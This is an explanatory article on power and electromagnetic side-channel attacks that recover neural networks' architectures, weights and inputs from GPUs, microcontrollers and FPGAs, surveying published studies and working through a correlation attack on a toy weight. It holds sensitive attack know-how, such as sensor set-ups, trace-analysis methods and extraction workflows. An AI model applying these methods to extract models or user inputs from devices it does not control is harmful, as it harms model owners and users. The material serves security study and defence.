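# Power and electromagnetic side-channel attacks on neural networks running on GPUs, and the classification of network steps

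## How a running neural network leaks through power and magnetic fields

A physical side-channel attack on a neural network recovers confidential details of the network from by-products of its computation, chiefly the power that the processor draws and the magnetic field around it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many arithmetic units that work in parallel. A GPU's power draw varies with the work it is doing, and a nearby sensor can record the changes. The series of readings from one run is called a trace, and the number of readings per second is the sampling rate, given in hertz or samples per second.

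Side-channel attacks come from cryptography. In the 1990s researchers used them to extract secret keys from smart cards, as Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) recount in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, and since 2018 others have applied them to neural networks. A trained network can cost millions of dollars to produce, and its owner often ships it inside cameras, drones and cars that other people control. Encrypting the stored file offers little protection against these attacks, because the chip still has to carry out the arithmetic.

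### Layers, steps and GPU kernels

A network passes its input through a stack of layers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recovered network designs from measurements at a GPU's power cable. They divide each layer into a short series of steps, each a single operation. A layer might consist of a convolution, then a pooling, then an activation. A convolution slides small grids of learned numbers (filters) across the input, multiplying and adding at each position. Pooling shrinks the result, for example by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. An activation applies a simple function to every number. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. In a fully connected step, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

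These steps differ greatly in how much computation they need, and so do different versions of the same step. A square filter k numbers wide, moving one position at a time across a square input n numbers wide, makes (n − k + 1)² stops and does k² multiplications at each. On an input 224 wide, a 3×3 filter needs about 444,000 multiplications and a 5×5 filter needs 1.21 million, nearly three times as many. The larger filter therefore takes longer or draws more power. Hyperparameters such as filter size and stride (how far the filter moves between stops) fix a layer's shape and affect the trace.

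Traces can depend on more than the number of multiplications. A 3×4 and a 4×3 filter need the same number on a square input, but their traces were distinguishable on a programmable accelerator chip. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) tested this pair in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), their review of the field.

On a GPU, each step normally runs as its own GPU kernel, which NVIDIA defines as a function that many threads execute in parallel. The threads can run at the same time because no result within a step depends on another result of the same step. Steps do depend on earlier steps, however, so pooling cannot begin until the convolution has produced its results. Common frameworks such as PyTorch therefore put the GPU kernels in a queue, and the GPU executes the operations of one queue in order, according to the *Asynchronous Execution* page of NVIDIA's programming guide.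 Most of the chip idles briefly between steps. Maia and colleagues saw these pauses as sharp drops in their traces, which marked where one step ended and the next began.

*Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025), a post from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, gives an optimistic estimate of 5 microseconds for the pause per GPU kernel on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The small language model in that post has 16 layers with seven kernels each, so the pauses add up to 560 microseconds per pass, compared with roughly 740 for reading all the weights from memory once. The power-cable sensor used by Maia and colleagues took a reading every 21 microseconds, so the drops that appear regularly in their traces, which came from older cards, presumably lasted longer than 5 microseconds.

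Engineers regard the pauses as waste and have begun to remove them. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) describes merging a model's entire forward pass, from input to output, into a single GPU kernel, and Cohere (2026), a language-model company, has since built a full serving system on the same idea. NVIDIA also lets programmers overlap the end of one GPU kernel with the start of the next. The drop in power between steps therefore depends on the software, and newer software can remove it. Without the pauses, steps with different demands should still draw different amounts of power, but it would be harder to find where each one starts.

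### From transistor to sensor

A transistor uses energy when it switches. Engineers approximate a chip's switching power as P = αCV²f, where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the circuit's capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Different steps of a neural network use different parts of the chip to different degrees, so α changes from step to step, and the current in the supply cable changes with it.

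Current produces a magnetic field. Around a single long wire, the field strength is B = μ₀I/(2πr), where I is the current, r the distance and μ₀ a physical constant. A card that draws 250 watts at 12 volts takes about 20 amperes. Five millimetres from a single wire carrying that current, the field is about 0.8 millitesla, roughly 16 times the Earth's. A real cable also contains return wires, whose opposite current cancels much of the field, so the field falls off faster than 1/r. Maia and colleagues state that it falls with the square of the distance, and they kept their sensor within millimetres of the cable. The sensor outputs a voltage proportional to the field, which a converter digitizes.

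What an attacker can learn depends on how much the trace reflects the data as well as the operation. Maia and colleagues found that their signal varied with the type of operation and the size of the input, but not visibly with the particular values. Larger batches (several inputs processed together) strengthened the signal until every core was busy, and after that only lengthened the run. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of power limits on NVIDIA's H100 and H200, by contrast measured differences of up to 100 watts, on chips with a 700-watt limit, depending on whether the arrays held random or constant numbers. The two findings are compatible because a constant array is an extreme case in which few bits flip, whereas ordinary images or sentences all cause similar amounts of switching. Values do affect power, but the effect of any single weight is tiny,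 and a slow sensor on the cable has little chance of isolating it.

Measurements at the power cable also blur fast events, because voltage regulators and capacitors sit between the cable and the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled the supply current of an H200 ten million times per second and found most of the signal from AI workloads below about 20 kilohertz. A recorder captures frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so even a sensor sampling at 47 kilohertz covers that band. Single multiplications happen on the timescale of the chip's clock, which runs at billions of cycles per second, so an attacker has to measure at the chip itself to observe them.

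### Near field and far field

Close to a source, in the near field, much of the energy stays bound to the source and the field weakens quickly with distance. Further out, in the far field, radiated waves remain, which an antenna can receive. A standard formula for the distance to the boundary is R = 2D²/λ, where D is the source's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) calculate the far-field boundary for an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with a clock of 2,565 megahertz. The wavelength is about 12 centimetres and the chip is 2.5 centimetres across, which gives R ≈ 2 × 0.025² / 0.12 ≈ 0.01 metres, or one centimetre. They add that something other than the chip may be radiating. If 30 centimetres of circuit board acted as the antenna, the same formula would put the boundary at 1.5 metres, beyond both of the positions they describe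 as far field, 25 and 100 centimetres. This possibility puts the far-field label in doubt but doesn't affect the measurements.

A supply cable less than a metre long radiates almost nothing at 20 kilohertz, where the wavelength is 15 kilometres, so its slow changes can't be picked up in the far field. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that information about the workload escapes. Memory clocks and voltage regulators on the card constantly emit electromagnetic waves, and the network's memory traffic varies the strength of those waves, as a voice does with an AM radio signal. The received signal is s(t) = A(t)cos(2πft + φ), where f is the frequency of the carrier wave, φ is its phase, and A(t) is the slowly changing strength that holds the information. A radio receiver tuned to f can discard the carrier and keep A(t), so the attacker doesn't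 need a recorder fast enough for gigahertz signals.

### What the sensors measure

The most direct sensor is a shunt, a small resistor in the supply line whose voltage is proportional to the current. It must be wired into the circuit, which is easy on a laboratory board but awkward on a working server. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used a hobby-priced measuring board of this type to study a microcontroller in *Guess My Weight*. A clamp-on current probe fits around the wires, so the circuit doesn't have to be cut. Gargiulo and Kulp put theirs around only the positive supply wires, because a probe around both the supply and return wires would read almost nothing. Their probe measures changes in current but not steady current.

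A magnetic sensor beside the cable is cheaper still. Maia and colleagues used a $3 chip, which they contrast with near-field probes costing $1,500 or more. A near-field probe measures the field over one small part of a chip, but it needs a fast oscilloscope, and the card's heatsink often has to be removed. Antennas with a software-defined radio (a receiver whose tuning and filtering happen in software) work from farther away but are less precise.

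GPUs report their own power, temperature and similar readings, known as telemetry, through software interfaces such as NVIDIA's NVML, so measuring power this way needs no added hardware. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters are more accurate but need dedicated equipment, while the built-in readings cover the whole board at sub-second intervals. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an error of about ±5 percent. A GPU kernel can finish thousands of times between two readings, so telemetry is more informative about whole workloads than about individual steps.

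| Sensor | Position | Sampling rate in a published set-up | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt | In the supply line | 29.48 million per second (Fillo and colleagues) | Has to be part of the circuit |
| Current probe | Around the supply wires | 10 million per second (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Needs access to the separate wires |
| Magnetic sensor, $3 | Millimetres from the cable | 47,000 per second (Maia and colleagues) | Misses very short steps |
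| Near-field probe | Directly over the chip | 20 billion per second (Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*) | Costly equipment, exposed chip |
| Antenna and software radio | 25 centimetres to 6 metres | 4 million (Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*) and 8 million per second (Xiao and colleagues) | Weak signal, much interference |
| Software power meter | None needed | Tens of updates per second (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Needs access to the machine's software |

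### Three secrets and their order

The 2024 systematisation by Horváth and colleagues sorts published attacks by whether they recover a network's architecture, weights or inputs. The architecture is the number, types, order and connections of the layers, together with their hyperparameters. The weights are the numbers learned in training, including the constants (biases) that some steps add. The inputs are whatever a user feeds in, such as a medical image or a question to a chatbot.

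An attacker usually needs a network's architecture before recovering its weights. To test a guess about a weight, the attacker must know which multiplication the weight enters, what the other factor is and roughly where in the trace the multiplication happens, all of which follow from the architecture. Every weight attack in the systematisation either recovers the architecture first or takes it as given. The attacker also needs the weights of earlier layers to recover those of later ones. In the first layer, the other factor is part of the input, which the attacker knows. In later layers, it is the output of earlier layers, which the attacker can compute only with the earlier weights.

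Errors made early carry over to later steps. Horváth and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the weights of MobileNet, a compact image classifier. Its accuracy stayed above 77.8 percent only if the altered weights had a correlation of at least 0.9994 with the true ones, whereas the best extraction they knew of reached 0.9975.

Recovering an input exactly requires both the architecture and the weights, since the input is then the only unknown in the multiplication. Some attacks recover an image's outline without the weights. Horváth and colleagues tried to identify only what the image showed, using neither the architecture nor the weights. They recorded electromagnetic traces while a programmable accelerator chip (a Xilinx ZCU 104 board) classified handwritten digits, and trained a separate classifier on 90 percent of the traces. It identified the digit correctly for 88.6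 percent of the remaining traces. The attack needed thousands of labelled traces from the same set-up, and there were only ten possible answers.

When the systematisation appeared, only six of the 27 attacks in its taxonomy targeted GPUs. Five of these tried to recover the network's architecture and one its weights; none tried to recover its inputs. The other 21 targeted ordinary processors, microcontrollers or programmable chips, which run fewer operations at once and give cleaner traces.

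### Three ways of reading a trace

In simple analysis, an attacker reads the sequence of operations from one or a few traces. A convolution produces a long, repetitive pattern and an activation produces a short one, and the duration of each pattern suggests the size of the operation. On a small processor, the attacker can do this by eye. Horváth and colleagues warn that on GPUs, where many operations run in parallel, even counting the layers in a trace often fails, and attackers tend to use a trained classifier instead.

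Correlation analysis tries to recover numerical values, such as a network's weights. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and, for each candidate value of a weight, calculates what the chip would have computed and predicts the power it would have used. The candidate whose predictions best match the measured power across all the traces is the attacker's estimate of the weight. The predictions generally use one of two rules. Under the Hamming-weight rule, power grows with the number of ones in the stored binary result. Under the Hamming-distance rule, it grows with the number of bits that flip when a new result overwrites the old one. For example, overwriting 0111 with 0100 gives a Hamming weight of one and a Hamming distance of two.

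Profiling means recording labelled traces on a device like the victim's before the attack, to train a classifier or statistical model. It can help recover any of the three secrets. Fillo and colleagues profiled an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7.37 megahertz. They connected a measuring board to its power supply and recorded 50,000 traces with weights they had chosen, to learn how the power varied with the Hamming weight of one product. They then fixed the weights and treated them as unknown. They knew the architecture and controlled the inputs, and 263 more traces were enough to recover all 32 bits of one first-layer weight in every trial. Traces from a GPU running thousands of threads are far noisier.

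### What the attacker has to start with

The literature assumes a fairly standard attacker. In Horváth and colleagues' summary, the attacker can get physically close to the device, can record power or electromagnetic traces, and owns an identical device for profiling, while the victim has no countermeasures. Attacks on weights also assume the attacker knows the inputs and architecture, and sometimes the hardware design. Most attacks in this literature are passive under the distinction drawn in the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), meaning that the attacker only observes the device and does not interfere with it, for example by disturbing the supply voltage.

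An attacker could plausibly get close to a camera or car they own, or to a machine they can access as an employee. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital worker fixing a probe to a portable ultrasound scanner. A stranger could much less plausibly get close to a machine in a guarded data centre. Attacks from a distance relax this requirement, and Xiao and colleagues also don't need to know the size of the input, though their results are best when the attacker knows the GPU model.

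The assumption that the attacker has an identical device deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Fillo and colleagues recorded their profiling and attack traces on the same physical board, reprogrammed in between, so their success rate does not reflect any differences between two copies of a chip. According to Horváth and colleagues, all the published architecture attacks they reviewed also assume that the victim network has a common design, with square filters and a small set of familiar layer types. Most deployed networks fit that description, but an unusual architecture worth stealing may well not.

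## The first attacks, 2018 to 2021

Researchers first attacked neural networks on small devices by measuring the devices' power use and magnetic fields. Between 2018 and 2020, they targeted microcontrollers, a hobbyist computer and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. Attacks on GPUs came later, and the first results were much coarser.

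### Recovering an input image from an FPGA

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) aimed to recover the images that a network was classifying. They attacked a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA on a SAKURA-G board, which is made for testing power attacks. They sampled its current 2.5 billion times per second with a 1-ohm shunt resistor and an oscilloscope. They assumed the attacker was an insider, either at the company hosting the accelerator or on the team that designed it, who knew the image size and the shape of the first layer but none of the weights.

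The attack exploits a circuit called a line buffer, which many FPGA designs use for convolution. The buffer holds the last few rows of the image. In each clock cycle, one new pixel enters, the filter moves one position, and the circuit calculates one output. The power used in a cycle therefore depends on only a few pixels. With a 3×3 filter, it depends on 12, the nine under the filter before the move and the three that the move adds. In simulations, the convolution circuit accounted for more than 80 percent of the line buffer's power.

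The raw trace blurs neighbouring cycles together because the chip's wiring behaves like a capacitor that charges quickly and drains slowly. Wei and colleagues fitted a charging and draining curve to each cycle and subtracted its tail from later cycles. This gave them one power value per cycle.

When the filter slides across a plain background, the numbers in the circuit barely change and the power stays low. An attacker who can only observe the power consumption sets a threshold and marks every cycle below it as background. The remaining cycles show the outline of the object. Wei and colleagues tried this on 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits on black backgrounds. With a 3×3 filter, they labelled 86.2 percent of pixels correctly as background or foreground. A separate classifier that recognises 99.2 percent of clean digits recognised 81.6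 percent of the digits from their recovered outlines.

A 5×5 filter reduced that figure to 64.6 percent. A single bright pixel under the filter raises power consumption, so a larger filter thickens the strokes, and the classifier mistook many of the thickened digits for eights.

An attacker who can run chosen images on the device beforehand can also recover shades of grey. Because 12 pixels with 256 shades each have 256¹², or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations, which is too many to try, Wei and colleagues profiled the device with 300 known images and recorded the power consumption that nine different filters produced at each position. During the attack, they compared the nine measurements at each position with these records and took the pixel patterns that had produced similar values. Neighbouring positions share pixels, so the team kept the patterns that agreed where they overlapped. The classifier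 recognised 89.8 percent of the 200 images rebuilt this way, compared with 15 percent when the team simply averaged the candidate patterns.

MNIST is an easy case because its digits are almost pure black and white and the profiling images came from the same collection as the secret ones. Wei and colleagues also tried a mammogram, and recovered the shape of the breast and some of the shading but little fine detail. The accelerator was simple and allowed only the values 1 and −1 inside the network. The researchers state that line buffers don't suit GPUs and that their method can't be applied directly to GPUs.

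In 2021, *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs* removed the need for a resistor and an oscilloscope. The attack estimated the supply voltage remotely with time-to-digital converters, circuits that measure very short delays. These delays change with the voltage. The attack recovered MNIST images from a similar two-valued network, with a correlation of up to 75 percent between the original and recovered images.

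### Reading a whole network from a microcontroller

Wei and colleagues assumed the architecture was known and did not recover the weights. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, tried to recover both. They developed the attack on an 8-bit microcontroller, the ATmega328P, and repeated it on a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3 running at 84 megahertz. They opened the chip's package mechanically, placed a Langer near-field probe over it, and recorded up to 500 million readings per second in the larger experiments. They argue that, with better antennas, the attack would also work on an unopened chip, but they didn't test this.

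Their attacker has physical access to the device and can feed it known inputs, but doesn't need the training data, the architecture or a second device to profile. The experiments made the attack easier by having the device signal the start and end of each computation, so that the oscilloscope recorded at the right time.

Batina and colleagues could see much of the architecture in the trace with the naked eye. Each neuron in this kind of network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation. This appears in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by a different pattern for the activation, so they could count the six neurons of a small test network directly. This method is called simple analysis. According to the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), Paul Kocher introduced it for cryptographic devices in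 the late 1990s.

An attacker could identify the activation function by how long it took to run. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and softmax, which turns a network's final numbers into probabilities, took about 814. Two other common functions, tanh and sigmoid, averaged 185 and 189 microseconds, but their fastest times were 52 and 152, so an attacker who tried many inputs could tell them apart.

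The boundaries between layers were harder to see, because every layer consists of the same two patterns. Batina and colleagues located the boundaries with correlation analysis, which they also used to recover the weights. To assign a neuron to a layer, they tried to recover its weights twice, first assuming that it received the network's input and then that it received the outputs of the neurons already found. Under the wrong assumption, the predicted products are wrong and the correlation is lower.

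### Correlation analysis on a small example

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input x by a secret weight w and stores the product. The attacker has narrowed w down to 3, 5 or 7, and measures the power as the chip stores the product for each of six inputs. Under the Hamming-weight rule, the attacker counts the ones in the binary form of the product that each guess predicts. For x = 11, a weight of 5 gives 55, or 110111 in binary, which has five ones. A weight of 3 gives 33, or 100001, which has two. The table uses made-up readings, in arbitrary units, for a chip whose true weight is 5.

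| Input x | Power reading | Ones if w = 3 | Ones if w = 5 | Ones if w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 38 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 48 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 39 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Correlation with the readings** | | **0.08** | **0.98** | **0.60** |

The last row contains the Pearson correlation, r = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²), where h is the predicted number of ones, p is the power reading, and a bar marks an average. It is 1 when the readings rise exactly linearly with the predictions and near 0 when the two have no linear relation. For w = 5, the average prediction is 3.67 and the average reading is 37. The numerator is 45 and the denominator is √(5.33 × 394) ≈ 45.8, so r ≈ 0.98 and the attacker picks 5.

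With only six readings, a wrong guess can correlate well by chance, and a guess of 7 still reaches 0.60. Real attacks use hundreds or thousands of traces to separate the right guess from the others. The attacker also doesn't know exactly when the chip stores the product, so they calculate the correlation at every point in the trace and look for the highest peak.

Collecting more traces does not correct every mistake. For any input, weights of 5 and 10 give products with the same number of ones in binary, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits to the left and adds a zero. The attacker needs other information to choose between them.

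Weights in a real network are rarely whole numbers. The 8-bit chip stored each one in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and 23 for the mantissa (its digits). Doubling a number in this format changes only the exponent. Batina and colleagues recovered the parts separately and combined them. In one version of the attack, they assumed that weights lay between −5 and 5 and tried values in steps of 0.01, which reduced the candidates from about four billion to 1,000.

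They used 1,000 traces for each test weight. In one of their examples, a wrong mantissa had the highest correlation, but the resulting weight was 0.890625 instead of 0.89. They argue that weights can be easier to attack than encryption keys, because a network can often tolerate a small error in a weight, while a key with one wrong bit is useless. The argument is weaker for large networks, where small errors accumulate, as in the MobileNet simulation by Horváth and colleagues.

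### From single weights to working copies

Batina and colleagues copied whole networks one layer at a time, starting from the input. On the Cortex-M3 they needed about twice as many traces as on the 8-bit chip. They copied a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, such a network has roughly 279,000 weights. The original classified 98.16 percent of images correctly and the copy 98.15 percent. The copy's weights differed from the originals by about 0.0025 on average.

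They also copied a small seven-layer convolutional network that uses whole numbers and sorts colour photographs into ten categories. The copy was 78.11 percent accurate, compared with 78.47 percent for the original. Identifying the correct weight took about 10,000 traces if the chip converted the product to an 8-bit number, but about 50,000 if the attacker had to use the longer intermediate value. For a different network, the researchers report slightly over one second per trace, after averaging ten recordings to reduce noise. At that pace, 50,000 traces would take about 14 hours, which is feasible for someone who owns the device but not for someone who has only a few minutes beside it.

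*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of this work, describes another attack, which the conference version left out. The attacker knows the weights and tries to recover the input from a single trace. Every neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the same input value by a different weight, so one trace contains many multiplications of the same unknown number. The attacker cuts the trace into pieces, one per multiplication, and runs correlation analysis on the pieces as if they were separate traces. The attack needed at least 20 multiplications to be reliable. It also needs a chip that performs them one at a time, because otherwise the trace can't be cut into single multiplications.

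### Getting by with less from the trace

If the victim uses a well-known network, an attacker may only have to work out which one it is. In *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack* (2019; journal version 2020), Xiang, Chen and colleagues tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. They used a data acquisition card to measure its voltage and current 400 times per second. That is too slow to show individual multiplications, but the 24 peaks from a batch of 24 images were easy to see.

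The researchers ran six common image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV3, two versions of ResNet and two of MobileNet. They reduced the power readings from every five images to their average, median and spread, and trained a standard classifier on 80 percent of these measurements. It identified the correct network for 96.5 percent of the rest. Engineers usually adapt a public network before using it, so the team added versions with changed final layers or, for ResNet, different numbers of building blocks. Accuracy fell only to 95.17 percent.

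The attacker has to know the candidate networks and record labelled traces of each. A network that wasn't among the candidates would still get one of the six labels. The training and test measurements also came from the same set-up, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on another Raspberry Pi.

Xiang and colleagues also tried to estimate what share of a network's weights are zero. A network with many zero weights can skip multiplications and use less power, so they set different shares of the weights to zero and trained a classifier to tell four levels apart. It was right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For AlexNet, the smallest of the four networks in this test, the figure was 54 percent. In their conclusion, they describe this as identifying "model parameters", which overstates the result because the attack only estimates the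 share of zeros. An attacker could get actual weights this way only by already having a public set of weights with a matching share of zeros.

In 2020 Yu and colleagues presented DeepEM, an attack that copied a large binarized network (one restricted to two values, like the network Wei and colleagues attacked) running on an FPGA. According to *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU* (Chmielewski and Weissbart, 2021), Yu and colleagues applied simple analysis to the electromagnetic traces but recovered the weights through active learning, in which the attacker sends carefully chosen inputs to the network and trains a copy on its outputs. This method doesn't require measuring individual multiplications, but the attacker must be able to query the network.

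### Why GPUs looked safer

Correlation analysis works well on a microcontroller because the chip stores one product at a time. A GPU stores many at once, and a sensor measures their combined effect. If N products are independent and vary by the same amount, the correlation between any one of them and the total is 1/√N, even with a perfect sensor. The number of traces an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, and therefore to N. For a small GPU with 128 cores all storing products at the same moment, the best possible correlation is about 0.09, and the attack takes about 128 times as many traces as it would if the chip stored one product at a time.

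Attacks on GPUs also faced practical obstacles. To compare thousands of traces, an attacker has to line them up so that the same multiplication falls at the same point in each. On a GPU the timing varies from run to run, and the operating system interrupts the work. NVIDIA doesn't disclose exactly how its libraries divide a multiplication among the cores.

Researchers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Batina and colleagues wrote that their method could be "directly adapted" to GPUs, noting that others had already attacked such chips. In 2015, for example, Luo and colleagues carried out a power attack on a GPU running AES, a standard encryption method. Chmielewski and Weissbart argued that the GPU's parallel design prevented them from simply repeating existing attacks on neural networks. Their argument was stronger in 2021, since neither team had shown that it could recover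 a network's weights from a GPU.

Parallelism hides the architecture much less, because dependent steps still run one after another. The first attacks on networks running on GPUs therefore focused on the order and size of the steps.

### Clues from memory traffic

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSniffer*, worked out networks' architectures from the traffic between a GPU and its memory. They assumed an attacker who owns a device containing the secret network, such as the computer in a self-driving car, and wants to attack other devices with the same network. The attacker taps the wires of the memory bus, which connects the GPU to its memory, and the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the main processor. The attack uses the times and addresses of the GPU's reads and writes, but not the data itself, so encrypting the data would not stop it.

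The 2019 preprint *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* describes an attack that could use a physical side channel or a tap on the wires, but its experiments used neither. The team ran networks on an NVIDIA K40 and emulated the tap with nvprof, NVIDIA's software for measuring program performance, so there is no sensor, sampling rate or distance to report. The experiments show what an attacker could do with good records of the memory traffic, but not how good a record a real tap or antenna would provide.

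Even with such records, the layers were hard to identify. NVIDIA's library has seven ways to calculate a convolution and selects one while the network is running. A single convolution can take more than ten GPU kernels, and some closely resemble the kernel for another type of layer. Hu and colleagues described each kernel by six numbers, including its duration and the amounts of data it read and wrote. When they tried to identify kernels from these numbers alone, they got about 30 percent wrong.

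They improved on this by borrowing a method from speech recognition. A listener can often guess a missed word from the rest of the sentence, and network layers also follow familiar patterns. For instance, a convolution is rarely followed directly by a fully connected layer. The team generated 8,500 random networks and trained a recurrent network, which processes sequences, on records from 80 percent of them, keeping the rest for checking. It learned to turn a long series of GPU kernels into a shorter series of layers.

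Hu and colleagues calculated the error rate by counting the layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, then dividing by the true number of layers. The error rate was 0.02 for VGG16, a simple chain of layers, and 0.04 for ResNet34, which has connections that skip layers. It rose to 0.132 for a large version of NASNet, which has a more complicated layout. On complex networks, a method that looked at each GPU kernel separately had an error rate of 0.5, while the method that used context had a rate of about 0.1.

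The memory addresses also showed how the layers connected. If one layer writes to an address and a later one reads from it, the first layer's output is probably an input to the second. The amount of memory traffic revealed the layer sizes. A ReLU layer fetches nearly all its input from the GPU's main memory, so the number of bytes it reads is close to the size of that input. The attacker can carry this size over to the neighbouring layers and then search for filter sizes and strides that fit.

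The team used the recovered architecture to create adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers often design these on a copy of the victim's network and hope that they also fool the original. The success rate was 14.6 to 25.5 percent without knowledge of the architecture and 75.9 percent with it. An attacker can therefore benefit from knowing the architecture without recovering the victim's weights.

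To imitate poor measurements, Hu and colleagues added random errors of up to 30 percent to the amounts of data read and written. The error rate on the randomly generated networks doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. This loss of accuracy is fairly mild, but the test assumed that the attacker could still tell where each GPU kernel began and ended, which is a large part of the problem when using an antenna or a current sensor.

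### Simple analysis of a GPU's emissions

Chmielewski and Weissbart measured the electromagnetic emissions of the GPU in an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. Its chip contains both a 128-core GPU and an ordinary Arm processor. They removed the heatsink, moved a near-field probe over the chip by hand to find the strongest signal, and recorded one billion readings per second. In a separate check at five billion readings per second, the signal's frequencies matched the GPU's 900-megahertz clock, which suggested that the signal came from the GPU rather than the Arm processor.

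The network had two convolutions, each followed by pooling, and then fully connected layers. It ran in PyTorch on a full Linux system. The trace showed a large burst of activity for each convolution, a smaller one for each pooling step and a single peak for each fully connected layer. When the researchers increased the number of fully connected layers from four to five and then six, the extra peaks were easy to see. Interruptions by other processes shifted the peaks in time but didn't hide them.

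Chmielewski and Weissbart found that the time a layer took grew roughly linearly with its number of neurons. They varied one layer from 30 to 100 neurons and averaged fifty traces for each size. A difference of one neuron was too small to detect reliably, so an attacker can only estimate the layer's size. Timing does not reveal the layer's size if the GPU has enough cores to calculate the whole layer at once, so a larger GPU would hide the size of larger layers.

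They identified activation functions by their running time, as Batina and colleagues had done on microcontrollers. The table compares the average times on the two chips. The microcontroller times are for a single activation, whereas the GPU times are for applying the function to 4,704 numbers.

| Activation | 8-bit microcontroller (Batina and colleagues) | Jetson Nano GPU (Chmielewski and Weissbart) |
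|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.0 microseconds | 33.5 microseconds |
| Tanh | 184.9 microseconds | 36.0 microseconds |
| Sigmoid | 189.1 microseconds | 43.3 microseconds |
| Softmax | 813.7 microseconds | 124.5 microseconds |

Sigmoid took about 32 times as long as ReLU on the microcontroller but only 1.3 times as long on the GPU, presumably because much of such a short run is spent starting and finishing the GPU kernel. The slowest ReLU run and the fastest tanh run both took 34 microseconds, so a single trace could leave the attacker unsure which function ran, although Chmielewski and Weissbart call recovering the activation trivial. The attacker also has to know how many numbers the function is processing, since that changes the time.

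The researchers describe their set-up as close to a real device, and in some ways it was, since they used a commercial product and standard software, and the attack needed only dozens of traces. But they also made the Jetson send a signal through one of its pins whenever the network was running, so that the oscilloscope recorded the right moment. Someone attacking a sealed product would have to find that moment without the signal. The researchers also knew the network in advance and changed one feature at a time. This shows that each feature affects the trace, but they didn't test whether an attacker could reconstruct a network whose features were all unknown.

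Chmielewski and Weissbart left the recovery of the convolutions' hyperparameters and the network's weights to future work. They suspected that an attacker would need profiling to recover the hyperparameters, and they expected correlation analysis to recover the weights if someone could overcome the noise and the parallel arithmetic. Researchers began to publish such attacks on GPUs in 2023.

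## Classifying network steps from a GPU's power cable, 2021 to 2022

Unlike Chmielewski and Weissbart, Maia and colleagues tried to read an entire unknown network from one trace. They trained a classifier to label each reading with the step the GPU was running at that moment, and tested it on networks outside its training set. They released a preprint in 2021 and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

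The researchers mainly targeted a Titan V, a high-end NVIDIA graphics card. They read the order of the steps from the labels and used it to estimate layer sizes and rebuild whole networks.

### A current sensor sold for $3

The sensor was a DRV425, a chip 4 millimetres square. Its data sheet, Texas Instruments' *DRV425 Fluxgate Magnetic-Field Sensor* (2015), lists among its intended uses measuring the current in busbars, the thick metal bars that distribute power inside electrical equipment. The attack similarly used it to sense the current in the GPU's power cable. Inside the chip, a feedback circuit sends current through a small coil until the coil's field cancels the field from outside. This current is proportional to the outside field, and the chip outputs it as a voltage. The chip can measure fields of up to 2 millitesla in either direction.

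Speed limited this set-up much more than precision did. A USB-204 converter turned the voltage into 12-bit numbers, whose 4,096 possible values divide the sensor's 4-millitesla range into steps of about 1 microtesla. Five millimetres from a single wire, a change of 1 microtesla corresponds to 25 milliamperes, or 0.3 watts on a 12-volt supply. The return wires make the true resolution coarser, but it is still fine enough to distinguish many power levels on a card that draws up to 250 watts. The sensor's own noise, calculated from the data sheet, is about 0.3 microtesla over its full frequency range.

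Maia and colleagues could put the sensor anywhere along the power cable, as long as it was within a few millimetres of the casing. It had to face the same way every time, because turning it over reverses the sign of the readings. In a workstation with several GPUs, interference was not a problem if the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

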